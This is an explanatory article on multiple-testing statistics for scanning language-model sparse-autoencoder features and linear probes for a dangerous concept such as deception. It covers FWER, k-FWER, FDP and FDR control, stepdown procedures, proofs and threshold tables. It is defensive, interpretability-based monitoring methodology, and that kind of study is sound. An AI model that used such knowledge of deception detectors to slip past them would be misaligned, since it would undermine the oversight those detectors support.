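# Controlling the false discovery proportion when scanning model features and probes for a dangerous concept

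## What is a spurious flag, and what can be promised about how many there are?

Multiple testing is the branch of statistics that deals with running many yes-or-no tests on one set of data. Each test has a small, known risk of a false alarm, so thousands of tests will almost certainly produce some. The field studies what a researcher can still guarantee about the list of results flagged by the tests. Geneticists ran into the problem when they began comparing thousands of genes at a time between healthy and diseased tissue, and genomics drove much of the theory. AI safety researchers now run into it when they search a language model for internal units that respond to a dangerous concept such as deception.

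A language model converts text into activations, which are long vectors of numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Nobody can read a concept directly from these numbers, so researchers look for it with sparse autoencoders and probes, both of which produce many candidates.

### Features and probes

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They use it because models seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, as overlapping directions, so a single neuron means little on its own. This hypothesis is called superposition. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. An encoder maps an activation vector x to a vector many times longer, f(x) = σ(W_enc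 x + b_enc), where σ sets low values to zero. A decoder then reconstructs x as W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the non-zero entries of f(x), so that only a few entries are active on any one token. Each entry is a feature, and its value on an input is the feature's activation.

The dictionaries are large. He and colleagues trained some with about 16,000 features and some with about 65,000. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of sparse autoencoders, covers every layer of each model, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. The smallest model in that release, with 1.7 billion parameters, has 28 layers of 32,768 features each, or 917,504 candidates. The running example from here on is a single layer of 32,768 features, the same size as the dictionary in Enkhbayar (2025), *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, which is one of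 the few attempts so far to control false discoveries among such features.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept. The best-studied kind, according to Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues in *Telling FIBS* (2026), is the linear probe, a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. Each probe is one candidate, so a team that tries ten layers, twenty token positions and five definitions of deception has a thousand candidates. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception probes on the raw activations of the model Gemma-2-27B with probes on its sparse-autoencoder features, and the sparse version scored about the same or slightly lower on most datasets. The choice between probes and features hardly matters for the statistics, because a scan needs only one number per candidate per prompt. A probe's score works as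 well as a feature's activation, as long as the team tests the probe on prompts that were not used to train it.

### The scan

A scan starts with prompts that someone has labelled as containing the concept or not. Labelling deception takes some care because the everyday word implies intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose a narrower target, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether they contain one, and estimated the labels' error rate at 0.74%.

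The team then runs the model on every prompt, records each feature's activation, and compares the two groups of prompts one feature at a time. Each comparison yields a p-value. The team applies a rule to the 32,768 p-values and reports the features that pass. Each reported feature is a flag. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports that practitioners usually find features through comparisons of this kind, ranking them by their correlation with a behaviour, by the difference between group averages, or by a separate test for each feature.

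In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran a small scan for features linked to task failure rather than deception. They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, 300 sentences to complete with the right person's name, and it got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each prompt, they averaged the activations of 24,576 features over the last three tokens. For each feature, they ran Welch's t-test, which compares two group averages without assuming that the groups vary equally. They then applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests, and 146 features remained flagged. The statistical part took less than thirty seconds on a laptop, so there is little reason to test fewer features, but each additional test is another chance for a spurious flag.

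### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The usual null hypothesis for a feature is that its activations follow the same distribution on prompts with the concept as on prompts without it. Welch's test has a slightly weaker null, that the two averages are equal, which can be true even if the activations vary more in one group. Flagging a feature means rejecting its null. A spurious flag is one whose null is true, which statisticians also call a false discovery or a false rejection.

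This definition is narrower than everyday usage, and a flag can be useless to a safety team without being spurious. The strongest flag in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scan was a feature that fired on the phrase "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase and on only 19 of the other 255, so the feature was related to failure in their data and its null was false, even though it only detected specific wording. A flag is also evidence of association, not causation. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The error rates in this section don't count either kind of mistake.

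A p-value p_i for feature i is valid if, whenever the null for that feature is true,

P(p_i ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

An unrelated feature then has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less, and at most a one-in-a-million chance of a p-value of one in a million or less. The second bound matters more in a large scan, because correcting for thousands of tests makes the cut-offs very small. Since the condition is an inequality, conservative p-values are still valid, and so are those that can take only a limited set of values.

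*Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005) shows how to construct such p-values. Suppose a null can be tested at every level α, and the set of outcomes that lead to rejection grows as α grows. The p-value is the smallest level at which the observed data would lead to rejection. If p ≤ u, the data must fall in the rejection set for level u + ε, for any small ε above zero. Under the null, that has probability at most u + ε. Since ε can be made as small as we like, the probability that p ≤ u is at most u.

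Another way to get a valid p-value is to shuffle the labels, as Roquain describes in *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010). The team randomly reassigns the labels "deceptive" and "honest" many times and recomputes the difference between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, with a difference at least as large as the original difference. All the guarantees below assume valid p-values, but validity can't be taken for granted with learned features, and a careless sampling plan can break it.

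### How many flags chance alone produces

Suppose that none of the 32,768 features has anything to do with deception, and that a team flags every feature with a p-value of at most 0.05. Each feature has a 5% chance of a flag, so the team should expect 32,768 × 0.05, or about 1,638 flags, all of them spurious. (If the p-values err on the side of caution, it should expect somewhat fewer.)

The average does not depend on how the features relate to one another, because expected counts add up, but the spread around the average does. If the tests were independent, the count would fall within about 80 of 1,638 in 95% of scans. If all the features were copies of one another, the team would flag all 32,768 in one scan out of twenty and none in the other nineteen, and the average would still be 1,638.

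Most flags can be spurious even when some features are truly related to deception. Suppose 300 features are, and the scan catches every one. The other 32,468 would still contribute about 1,623 spurious flags, so 84% of the team's roughly 1,923 flags would be spurious, and the list would not show which. Roquain does the same arithmetic for genes, where 10,000 tests at a level of 0.1 yield 1,000 false discoveries if no gene matters and 500 if half of them do. If Moghadasi and Ghaderi had used 0.05 without a correction, they could have expected up to about 1,200 spurious flags, several times as many flags as they reported.

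Enkhbayar, who described this problem for sparse autoencoders, complains that researchers often pick out features that look interpretable, or report correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons. In both cases, readers can't judge what share of the listed features are there by chance.

### Five ways to measure the error

Let R be the number of flags in a scan and V the number of spurious ones. The team can see R but not V, though it can choose a procedure that puts a probabilistic limit on V or on the ratio of V to R. The table gives the five measures in common use, with example values and the sentence each would justify in a report.

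| Measure | Definition | Sentence for a report |
|---|---|---|
| Familywise error rate (FWER), at 0.05 | P(V ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 | "With 95% confidence, none of these flags is spurious." |
| k-FWER, with k = 50, at 0.05 | P(V ≥ 50) ≤ 0.05 | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 50 of these flags are spurious." |
| False discovery proportion (FDP) | V / R, or 0 if R = 0 | "Of these 120 flags, 12 are spurious, a share of 10%." |
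| FDP control at (γ, α) = (0.1, 0.05) | P(FDP > 0.1) ≤ 0.05 | "With 95% confidence, at most 10% of these flags are spurious." |
| False discovery rate (FDR), at 0.1 | E(FDP) ≤ 0.1 | "Over repeated scans, our procedure gives lists with an average spurious share of at most 10%." |

Of the five, only the FDP is a property of one list rather than of a procedure. A team can state it only where it knows the answers in advance, as in a simulation. *New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic* (2013) traces the idea to Eklund, who proposed it in the 1960s as an answer to what he called the "mass-significance problem". The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg made it popular in 1995, when they introduced the FDR.

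"With 95% confidence" means that if the team repeated the whole scan many times with fresh prompts, the statement would be wrong in at most 5% of the repetitions. The 95% is a rate over those repetitions, not the probability that the statement is true of a particular list. For example, if no feature is related to the concept, a procedure with a FWER of 0.05 returns an empty list in at least 95% of scans. The guarantee holds even though every flag in the remaining scans is spurious.

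The FWER is the oldest and strictest of the measures. It suits a team that will act on each flag separately. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose it over the FDR because they meant to read every flagged feature against its catalogue description, and a wrong flag would have misled them directly. But Lehmann and Romano point out that with tens or hundreds of thousands of tests, a procedure that allows no false rejection has little chance of detecting any individual effect. The features it misses may be the ones the team was looking for.

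The k-FWER relaxes the demand by allowing up to k − 1 spurious flags. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing*, consider this too conservative as well when the number of tests is large, because the allowance stays at a small fixed number. A fixed allowance is also less informative for shorter lists. If a team can guarantee "fewer than 50 spurious flags, with 95% confidence", then at that confidence level at most 2.5% of a list of 2,000 is spurious, but up to 82% of a list of 60 could be. For a list of 49 or fewer, the guarantee rules out nothing. Lehmann and Romano note, without recommending it, that a procedure can always reject the k − 1 hypotheses with the smallest p-values, whatever the data, and still control the k-FWER. A team with k = 50 could therefore report 49 flags from pure noise without violating the guarantee.

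FDP control allows more spurious flags on longer lists. The FDP exceeds γ exactly when the number of spurious flags reaches ⌊γR⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. With γ = 0.1, the team tolerates 6 spurious flags on a list of 60 and 200 on a list of 2,000. It tolerates none on a list of nine or fewer, so FDP control is as strict as FWER control for short lists. Setting γ = 0 makes it the same as FWER control for lists of any length, just as setting k = 1 does for k-FWER control.

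For most scans, the share of flags that are spurious seems to be the measure that best matches what readers want to know. A team that passes a list on for closer study mainly needs to know how much of that work will be wasted. If a given number of spurious flags would do the same harm however long the list is, for instance because each flag might trigger a costly change to a deployed model, a bound on the count is the better choice.

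### Why an FDR of 0.1 does not bound this scan's list

The FDR is by far the most popular measure for large scans, and readers often mistake it for the measure above it in the table. Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 candidate features at a target FDR of 0.1, and wrote that researchers can now report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". That is a claim about the FDP of one list, but FDR control only supports a claim about the average FDP over many lists. Enkhbayar's methods section comes closer to this with "we expect at most 10%".

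The proportion of false flags in a single scan can be very far from the FDR. A procedure that returned a perfect list in nine scans out of ten, and an entirely false one in the tenth, would have an FDR of exactly 0.1. A team that ran the tenth scan would have no warning. *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021) gives a less extreme example in which half of all trials produce lists that are 20% false and the other half produce no flags, which counts as zero. The FDR is again 0.1, but every list that contains any flags has twice that proportion of false ones.

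Enkhbayar's sentence could be false in nearly every scan. A procedure might always return 129 flags, with 13 spurious in 99 out of 100 scans and none in the other. Thirteen in 129 is 10.08%, and the average over all the scans is 9.98%. The procedure therefore controls the FDR at 0.1, but "at most 10%" is wrong in 99% of scans. The excess is trivial here, but the definition of the FDR doesn't require it to be small.

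How much the FDP varies depends on the procedure and the data. In simulations with 1,000 hypotheses and an FDR bound of 0.05, *FDR control with adaptive procedures and FDR monotonicity* (2009) found that when an idealised procedure had an average FDP at the bound, its FDP exceeded 0.05 in about half of the runs. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure had an average FDP well below the bound, so its FDP exceeded 0.05 far less often. Dependence between tests adds to the variation. Zheng and colleagues cite work in which weak dependence changes the variance of the FDP but not its large-sample average.

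### Converting one guarantee into the other

The two guarantees are still related, and a few lines of algebra are enough to get from one to the other. Romano and Shaikh (2006), in *Stepup Procedures for Control of Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, start from any random quantity X between 0 and 1 and split its average at γ:

E(X) = E(X | X ≤ γ) · P(X ≤ γ) + E(X | X > γ) · P(X > γ).

Put the FDP in place of X. For the step from FDR to FDP, drop the first term, which cannot be negative. In the second term the conditional average is at least γ, so E(FDP) ≥ γ · P(FDP > γ). If the FDR is at most q, it follows that

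P(FDP > γ) ≤ q/γ.

This is Markov's inequality. With q = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 the bound equals 1, so it rules nothing out, which is why the imaginary procedure with 129 flags could go wrong so often. With γ = 0.2 the bound is 0.5, and with γ = 0.5 it is 0.2. A team that wants FDP control at (0.1, 0.05) by this route must run its FDR procedure at q = 0.005, twenty times stricter than the customary 0.1. Romano and Shaikh (2006), in *On stepdown control of the false discovery proportion*, call the conversion very crude for this reason. It is crude because it has to cover the worst case, which can occur. In the example with lists that are 20% false half of the time, the chance of an FDP of 0.2 or more is exactly 0.5, which equals the bound.

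For the opposite step, replace each conditional average by its largest possible value, γ in the first term and 1 in the second. Let π stand for P(FDP > γ). Then

FDR ≤ γ(1 − π) + π = γ + (1 − γ)π.

The right-hand side grows with π, and FDP control at (γ, α) keeps π at or below α, so

FDR ≤ γ(1 − α) + α.

At (0.1, 0.05) this gives an FDR bound of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.145. A team that controls the FDP at customary levels therefore also gets a respectable bound on the FDR, but controlling the FDR at its customary levels guarantees rather little about the FDP.

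A middle course is to set α = 1/2. The condition becomes P(FDP > γ) ≤ 1/2, so the median of the FDP is at most γ. If a team ran such a procedure on many independent datasets, at least half of the lists would have a spurious share of γ or less. Hemerik (2025), in *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion*, recommends this choice because FDP control finds relatively little when γ and α are both small. Hemerik, Solari and Goeman (2022), in *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion*, present their own method as comparable to Benjamini–Hochberg, except that it controls the median of the FDP instead of the mean.

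The median is easier to explain than the mean, but bounding it does not limit the FDP in the lists above the median. At γ = 0.1 and α = 1/2, the conversion yields an FDR bound of only 0.55, because every flag in those lists could be false. Conversely, an FDR of 0.1 implies a median FDP of at most 0.2. A median bound may be enough for a first pass over a dictionary, with a second test to follow, but it is weak support for a claim that a particular set of features detects deception.

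### Strong and weak control

All of these guarantees must hold no matter which features are related to the concept. Lehmann and Romano require the bound to hold for every possible combination of true and false nulls, which statisticians call strong control. Weak control requires the bound only when every null is true.

When any flag would be spurious, the FDP is 1 if there are any flags and 0 if there are none. Roquain points out that the FWER, the FDR and the probability that the FDP exceeds γ (for any γ below 1) then all equal the probability of flagging anything. Controlling the FDR at 0.1 therefore permits spurious flags in one scan out of ten, and controlling the FDP with α = 0.05 permits them in one out of twenty.

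Romano and Shaikh describe weak control, which guarantees a limit on errors only when every null is true, as not particularly useful for multiple testing. A simple two-stage rule shows why. If the smallest of the 32,768 p-values is above 0.05/32,768, the rule flags nothing. Otherwise, it goes on to a second stage and flags every feature with a p-value of 0.05 or less. When every null is true, the chance of reaching the second stage is at most 32,768 × 0.05/32,768 = 0.05, so the rule has weak control of both the FWER and the FDR. But if one feature responds strongly to deception, the rule almost always reaches the second stage, and the team flags that feature together with about 1,638 of the 32,767 unrelated ones. More than 99.9% of the list is then spurious.

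The same caution applies to a popular sanity check, in which a team shuffles the labels on its prompts, repeats the scan many times, and finds that it hardly ever flags anything. Shuffling makes every null true at once. The check can expose a procedure that fails even in that case, but the two-stage rule would pass it, so passing does not show how many spurious flags would accompany a real one.

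## How does a stepdown procedure bound the false flags?

The two-stage rule fails because a single strong flag relaxes the threshold for every other feature from 0.05/32,768 to 0.05. A stepdown procedure also relaxes its threshold as flags accumulate, but slowly enough to keep the error rate at or below α.

The team fixes critical values α_1 ≤ … ≤ α_s before it sees the data, then sorts its p-values so that p(1) ≤ … ≤ p(s). It compares p(1) with α_1, p(2) with α_2, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its critical value. It flags only the features before that point, so it flags nothing if p(1) exceeds α_1.

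Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives an example with the p-values 0.007, 0.024, 0.030 and 0.185 and the critical values 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.040. The procedure flags only the first hypothesis, because it stops at the second p-value, 0.024, which is above 0.020. It doesn't flag the third, even though that p-value meets its critical value. The name "stepdown" is confusing because the procedure works from the smallest p-value to the largest. It makes more sense for test statistics, which the procedure takes from largest to smallest.

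The guarantee depends entirely on the choice of critical values.

### Holm's critical values

The simplest correction for many tests is Bonferroni's, which compares every p-value with α/s. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that a stepdown procedure can do better with

α_i = α/(s − i + 1).

The procedure still compares the smallest p-value with α/s, but it compares the next smallest with α/(s − 1), and so on up to the largest, which it compares with α. At each step, it in effect applies Bonferroni's correction to the hypotheses it has not yet rejected.

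To prove that this controls the FWER, let s₀ be the number of true nulls, which the team does not know. Each true null's p-value has a chance of at most α/s₀ of being at or below α/s₀, so the chance that any of them is that low is at most s₀ × α/s₀ = α. With probability at least 1 − α, then, every true null has a p-value above α/s₀. In that case, let i be the position of the first true null in the sorted list. The i − 1 features ahead of it all have false nulls, and only s − s₀ such features exist, so s − i + 1 is at least s₀. The critical value at position i is therefore at most α/s₀. The p-value there is larger, so the procedure stops at that position or earlier and makes no spurious flags.

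Holm illustrated the gain with ten independent tests, four with no effect, four with a very strong one and two with a moderate one. The probability of detecting both moderate effects was 0.439 with Bonferroni's correction and 0.565 with the stepdown version. In a scan of model features the gain is usually tiny, because the flags are a small part of the dictionary. After the 146 flags in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scan of 24,576 features, Holm's threshold was only 0.6% higher than at the start. But Holm's procedure flags everything that Bonferroni's does and needs no extra assumptions, so a team has no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

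### Allowing up to k − 1 spurious flags

For a team that can tolerate a few spurious flags, Lehmann and Romano generalise Holm's critical values to

α_i = kα/s for i ≤ k, and α_i = kα/(s + k − i) for i > k.

With k = 1 these are Holm's values. With k = 50 the first 50 thresholds are 50 times Bonferroni's.

The proof that they control the k-FWER is similar, but it uses the number of small p-values rather than whether any is small. On average, at most s₀ × kα/s₀ = kα true nulls have p-values at or below kα/s₀, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that k or more do is at most α. If the procedure makes k or more spurious flags, it must have flagged the feature whose p-value is q(k). Ahead of that feature are k − 1 true nulls and at most s − s₀ false nulls, so its position i is at most s − s₀ + k, and its critical value is at most kα/s₀. Since the feature was flagged, q(k) ≤ kα/s₀, which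 happens with probability at most α.

Neither proof requires any assumption about how the p-values relate to one another. The guarantees therefore hold whether the features are independent, near-copies of one another, or related in some unknown way, as long as each p-value is valid.

A team can't improve the procedure by raising the thresholds from the k-th onwards. Lehmann and Romano prove this by constructing, for each position i ≥ k, p-values for which the error rate is exactly α and any increase in α_i pushes it higher. In the construction for i = k, every null is true. In each scan, k randomly chosen hypotheses out of s share one p-value, drawn uniformly between 0 and k/s, and the others get p-values drawn uniformly between k/s and 1. Each hypothesis then has a uniform p-value over many scans. But with probability α, the shared p-value is at or below kα/s, and the procedure makes k false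 flags at once.

Only the first k − 1 thresholds can be raised, because the k-FWER always allows k − 1 rejections, even if all of them are false. Guo and Rao (2008), in *On Stepwise Control of the Generalized Familywise Error Rate*, therefore reject the first k − 1 hypotheses automatically, whereas Lehmann and Romano keep those thresholds at kα/s.

After their 2005 paper was accepted, Lehmann and Romano learned that Hommel and Hoffmann had published the same critical values for the k-FWER procedure in the 1980s, without a proof for the stepdown version. Hommel and Hoffmann credited Victor with the idea of limiting the number of errors. Victor had also suggested limiting the proportion, but Hommel and Hoffmann did not pursue this because they "could not find suitable procedures satisfying this criterion".

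A stepdown procedure with a small k may offer little advantage over Holm's procedure. Hemerik tested which of 279 variables helped to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa. Holm's procedure rejected 36 hypotheses. The stepdown procedure with k = 5 rejected 37, but its guarantee allows up to four false rejections. Among the 31 numerical variables alone, Holm's procedure rejected 10 and the stepdown procedure rejected 14, so both support the conclusion that at least ten rejections are correct.

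### From a fixed count to a proportion

To control the FDP, the allowance has to grow with the list. A list of i flags breaks the limit once ⌊γi⌋ + 1 of them are spurious, so Lehmann and Romano put k = ⌊γi⌋ + 1 into the k-FWER formula at each position:

α_i = (⌊γi⌋ + 1)α / (s + ⌊γi⌋ + 1 − i).

With γ = 0.1, k is 1 for the first nine positions, so the thresholds there are the same as Holm's. At the tenth position, k rises to 2 and the thresholds become roughly twice Holm's. After that, k rises by 1 every ten positions.

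Romano and Wolf's *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing* (2007) applies the same idea by running complete k-FWER procedures in sequence. As Hemerik describes it, the team starts with k = 1 and reports the result if the list is too short to allow one false flag, which for γ = 0.1 means fewer than nine flags. Otherwise, the team runs a procedure with k = 2 and stops if it gets fewer than 19 flags, then tries k = 3, and so on. If each run uses the k-FWER critical values above, this is Lehmann and Romano's procedure. The team can also use k-FWER procedures that estimate the dependence between tests from the data.

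Hemerik compares these procedures on measurements of 4,088 genes in 71 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. At α = 0.05, Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures both linked 53 genes to the production rate. Lehmann and Romano's procedure, with γ = 0.1, linked 103, with 95% confidence that at most 10 are spurious. Romano and Wolf's procedure linked 201 when its thresholds came from 999 random permutations of the data. Allowing up to 10% spurious flags instead of none roughly doubled the list, and using the dependence in the data nearly doubled it again.

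However, this derivation of the critical values is only a heuristic. The k-FWER guarantee applies to a k chosen in advance, but here the relevant k depends on where the procedure stops, which depends on the data. For each k, there is a chance of up to α that too many true nulls have small p-values. If the failures for different values of k happen in different scans, their probabilities add up.

### Two conditions that are enough

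Lehmann and Romano give two conditions that rule this out, and a team needs only one of them. One is that the p-value of each true null remains valid given the p-values of all the false nulls:

P(q_i ≤ u | p-values of the false nulls) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

This holds, for example, if the features unrelated to deception are independent of the related ones. The unrelated features can depend on one another in any way.

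The condition works because it fixes k. Take 100 hypotheses, of which five are false and have p-values below α_1, and let γ = 0.1. The procedure is sure to flag those five, so even one spurious flag makes the FDP at least 1/6, which exceeds γ. A spurious flag requires some true null to have a p-value at or below α_6 = α/(100 + 1 − 6) = α/95. There are 95 true nulls, so the probability of this is at most 95 × α/95 = α. Other false-null p-values lead to a different critical position and a different k, but once they are known, there is only one k to consider.

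The alternative condition is that the true-null p-values satisfy Simes' inequality:

P(q(1) ≤ α/s₀ or q(2) ≤ 2α/s₀ or … or q(s₀) ≤ α) ≤ α.

Bonferroni's argument bounds the probability that q(1) ≤ α/s₀. Simes' inequality gives the same bound, α, for the probability that q(i) ≤ iα/s₀ for at least one i from 1 to s₀. This probability is exactly α when the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. The inequality also holds for many kinds of positive dependence, in which p-values tend to be small together, and Hemerik remarks that it is quite hard to find a dependence structure that violates it.

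Guo, He and Sarkar (2014), in *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Proportion*, need only a few lines to show why this is enough. Suppose a list of R flags contains V spurious ones and the FDP exceeds γ. Then V is at least g = ⌊γR⌋ + 1. All the spurious flags have p-values at or below the last critical value used, so

q(V) ≤ α_R = gα/(s − R + g) ≤ Vα/(s − R + V).

The last step holds because the fraction grows with g. The denominator s − R + V is the number of unflagged features plus the number of false flags. Every true null is in one of these two groups, so the denominator is at least s₀. So q(V) ≤ Vα/s₀, which is one of the events in Simes' inequality.

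Learned features are often correlated, and a team can't check either condition directly because it doesn't know which nulls are true. It therefore matters how badly the procedure can fail when neither condition holds.

### The counting lemma

A lemma in Lehmann and Romano gives the worst case exactly. Take t valid p-values in order and any rising thresholds 0 = β_0 ≤ β_1 ≤ … ≤ β_m ≤ 1, with m at most t. Then, whatever the dependence,

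P(p(1) ≤ β_1 or … or p(m) ≤ β_m) ≤ t × Σ (β_i − β_{i−1})/i, summed from i = 1 to m.

The division by i comes from the number of small p-values needed to meet each threshold. The thresholds divide the small p-values into bands, and if the p-values are uniform, an average of t(β_i − β_{i−1}) land in band i, between β_{i−1} and β_i. One p-value in the first band is enough for p(1) ≤ β_1, but p(2) ≤ β_2 requires two at or below β_2, and p(3) ≤ β_3 requires three at or below β_3. The probability that p(i) ≤ β_i for at least one i is highest when no scan has more small p-values than it needs, so that p-values land in band i exactly i at a time. That can happen in a fraction t(β_i − β_{i−1})/i of scans, and adding these fractions gives the bound.

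For the formal proof, let J be the first index i at which p(i) ≤ β_i, and let θ_i be the probability that J = i. If J is at most j, then at least J of the p-values are at or below β_j. Taking averages gives

θ_1 + 2θ_2 + … + jθ_j ≤ tβ_j for every j from 1 to m.

We multiply the j-th of these inequalities by 1/j − 1/(j + 1) for j < m, and the last by 1/m, then add them all. On the left, the factors multiplying iθ_i sum to 1/i, so the total is θ_1 + … + θ_m, the probability we want to bound. Rearranging the right-hand side gives the bound.

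If the bound is at most 1, some joint distribution attains it. *A Sufficient Criterion for Control of Generalised Error Rates in Multiple Testing* (2018) calls the lemma a generalised Bonferroni inequality and notes that Hommel, Röhmel and Streitberg, and Falk found related inequalities in the 1980s.

### A case where the error reaches 1.48α

Romano and Shaikh use the lemma to show that the FDP procedure can fail. They take 100 hypotheses, 90 of them true, and γ = 0.1. Of the ten false nulls, eight always have a p-value of zero. The p-values of the other two depend on the true nulls. Both are 1 if q(1) ≤ α/92 and zero otherwise.

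In scans where q(1) ≤ α/92, the procedure flags eight of the ten false nulls and then reaches q(1) in ninth place, where the critical value is α/(100 + 1 − 9) = α/92. It flags that feature too, so one of the nine flags is false, or 11%. The other two false nulls have p-values of 1, so they aren't flagged and can't lower this proportion.

In the other scans, the procedure flags all ten false nulls. One spurious flag in eleven would be only 9%, so it takes two to exceed the limit. The eleventh critical value is 2α/91 and the twelfth is slightly higher, so the procedure makes two spurious flags whenever q(2) ≤ 2α/91.

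The FDP therefore exceeds 0.1 if q(1) ≤ α/92 or q(2) ≤ 2α/91. By the lemma, with t = 90, the probability of this is at most

90 × [α/92 + (2α/91 − α/92)/2] ≈ 1.48α,

and some joint distribution of the true-null p-values attains it. At α = 0.05, the procedure breaks its promise in 7.4% of scans instead of 5%. In about 4.9% of scans there is a single very small p-value among the true nulls, just when one is enough to do damage. In another 2.5% there are two moderately small ones, just when two are enough.

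This example is contrived, because two real effects have to disappear exactly when their absence does the most harm. Romano and Shaikh construct a worse case with 1,000 hypotheses, of which 712 are true. The error probability there is at least 3.22α, or about 16% at α = 0.05.

### Two repairs: the constants C and D

The remedy is to divide every critical value by a constant large enough to cover the worst case. Lehmann and Romano obtain theirs by applying the lemma to the events in Simes' inequality. The thresholds iα/s₀ are evenly spaced, each α/s₀ above the one before, so with t = s₀ the bound becomes

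α × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) = αC_m.

C_m is the harmonic sum, which is roughly ln(m) + 0.58. The number of events, m, need not be as large as s₀. Even if the procedure flagged everything, the FDP would exceed γ once ⌊γs⌋ + 1 flags were spurious, so m = ⌊γs⌋ + 1 is enough. Dividing every α_i by C_m with this m therefore controls the FDP under arbitrary dependence.

Romano and Shaikh found that this overcorrects. With γ = 0.1, a single spurious flag can push the share over the limit only if the list has at most nine flags. The critical value in force is then at most α/(s − 8), whereas the harmonic repair assumes α/s₀, which is higher unless nearly all the nulls are true. In general, m spurious flags can first exceed the limit only on a list of at most ⌈m/γ⌉ − 1, where these brackets mean rounding up. The thresholds that matter are therefore αβ_m, with

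β_m = m / max(s + m − ⌈m/γ⌉ + 1, s₀).

Romano and Shaikh substitute these for Simes' thresholds in the lemma. The factor that multiplies α is then s₀ × Σ (β_m − β_{m−1})/m, where the sum runs up to the largest number of spurious flags that can first break the limit. Since s₀ is unknown, they compute the factor for every possible s₀ and call the largest result D. D has no convenient formula, but a short program can compute it.

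For 100 hypotheses and γ = 0.1, D is 2.04 and C is 3.02. For 5,000 hypotheses, D is 4.62 and C is 6.79, so the thresholds with D are 47% higher. Both corrections give the same guarantee and require only valid p-values, so D is the better choice. A team can apply it by multiplying all its p-values by D and running the uncorrected procedure. Hemerik points to the R package FDX for this, and warns that the package's `alpha` argument is the tolerated proportion γ.

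Raising all the repaired thresholds by the same factor can gain little more. In the example with 712 true nulls, D is 3.42 and the error of the uncorrected procedure is at least 3.22α, so raising them all by more than about 6% would break the guarantee. To raise individual thresholds further, *A Sufficient Criterion for Control of Generalised Error Rates in Multiple Testing* turns the lemma's bound for each s₀ into a linear inequality in the critical values, then uses linear programming to find larger values that satisfy all the inequalities. The gains were considerably smaller for Romano and Shaikh's critical values than for critical values that rise in proportion to i.

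### The thresholds for 32,768 features

For the running example with γ = 0.1, the harmonic sum has ⌊3,276.8⌋ + 1 = 3,277 terms, and C is about 8.67. Romano and Shaikh's published table stops at 5,000 hypotheses, but by their definition D is about 6.14 for 32,768. The table below shows how small a p-value must be at four positions in the sorted list when α = 0.05.

| Procedure | Assumption about dependence | 1st | 10th | 100th | 1,000th |
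|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | none | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 1.5×10⁻⁶ |
| Holm | none | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 1.6×10⁻⁶ |
| k-FWER, k = 50 | none | 7.6×10⁻⁵ | 7.6×10⁻⁵ | 7.6×10⁻⁵ | 7.9×10⁻⁵ |
| FDP, γ = 0.1 | either of the two conditions | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 3.1×10⁻⁶ | 1.7×10⁻⁵ | 1.6×10⁻⁴ |
| FDP, divided by C | none | 1.8×10⁻⁷ | 3.5×10⁻⁷ | 1.9×10⁻⁶ | 1.8×10⁻⁵ |
| FDP, divided by D | none | 2.5×10⁻⁷ | 5.0×10⁻⁷ | 2.7×10⁻⁶ | 2.6×10⁻⁵ |

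The uncorrected FDP thresholds start at Holm's level, equal the k-FWER thresholds for k = 50 from the 490th position to the 499th, where ⌊γi⌋ + 1 is 50, and are higher after that. A team that expects a few dozen real features gets much higher thresholds from the k-FWER procedure, but the 49 errors it permits could make up most of such a short list.

Both repaired procedures start with thresholds well below Holm's. The version with C first exceeds Holm's threshold at the 80th position, and the version with D at the 60th. A team that can't justify either condition and expects a short list is therefore better off with Holm's procedure, which also needs neither condition and gives a stronger guarantee by limiting the chance of even one false flag. The team has to choose before it sees the p-values, because if it ran both procedures at α = 0.05 and kept the longer list, the chance of that list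 violating its guarantee could be as high as 10%.

These thresholds also determine how much computing a permutation test needs. A p-value from shuffled labels can't be smaller than one divided by the number of arrangements, counting the original. To be able to flag anything, a team needs about 13,000 arrangements with k = 50, about 655,000 with Holm's procedure and about 5.7 million with the harmonic repair.

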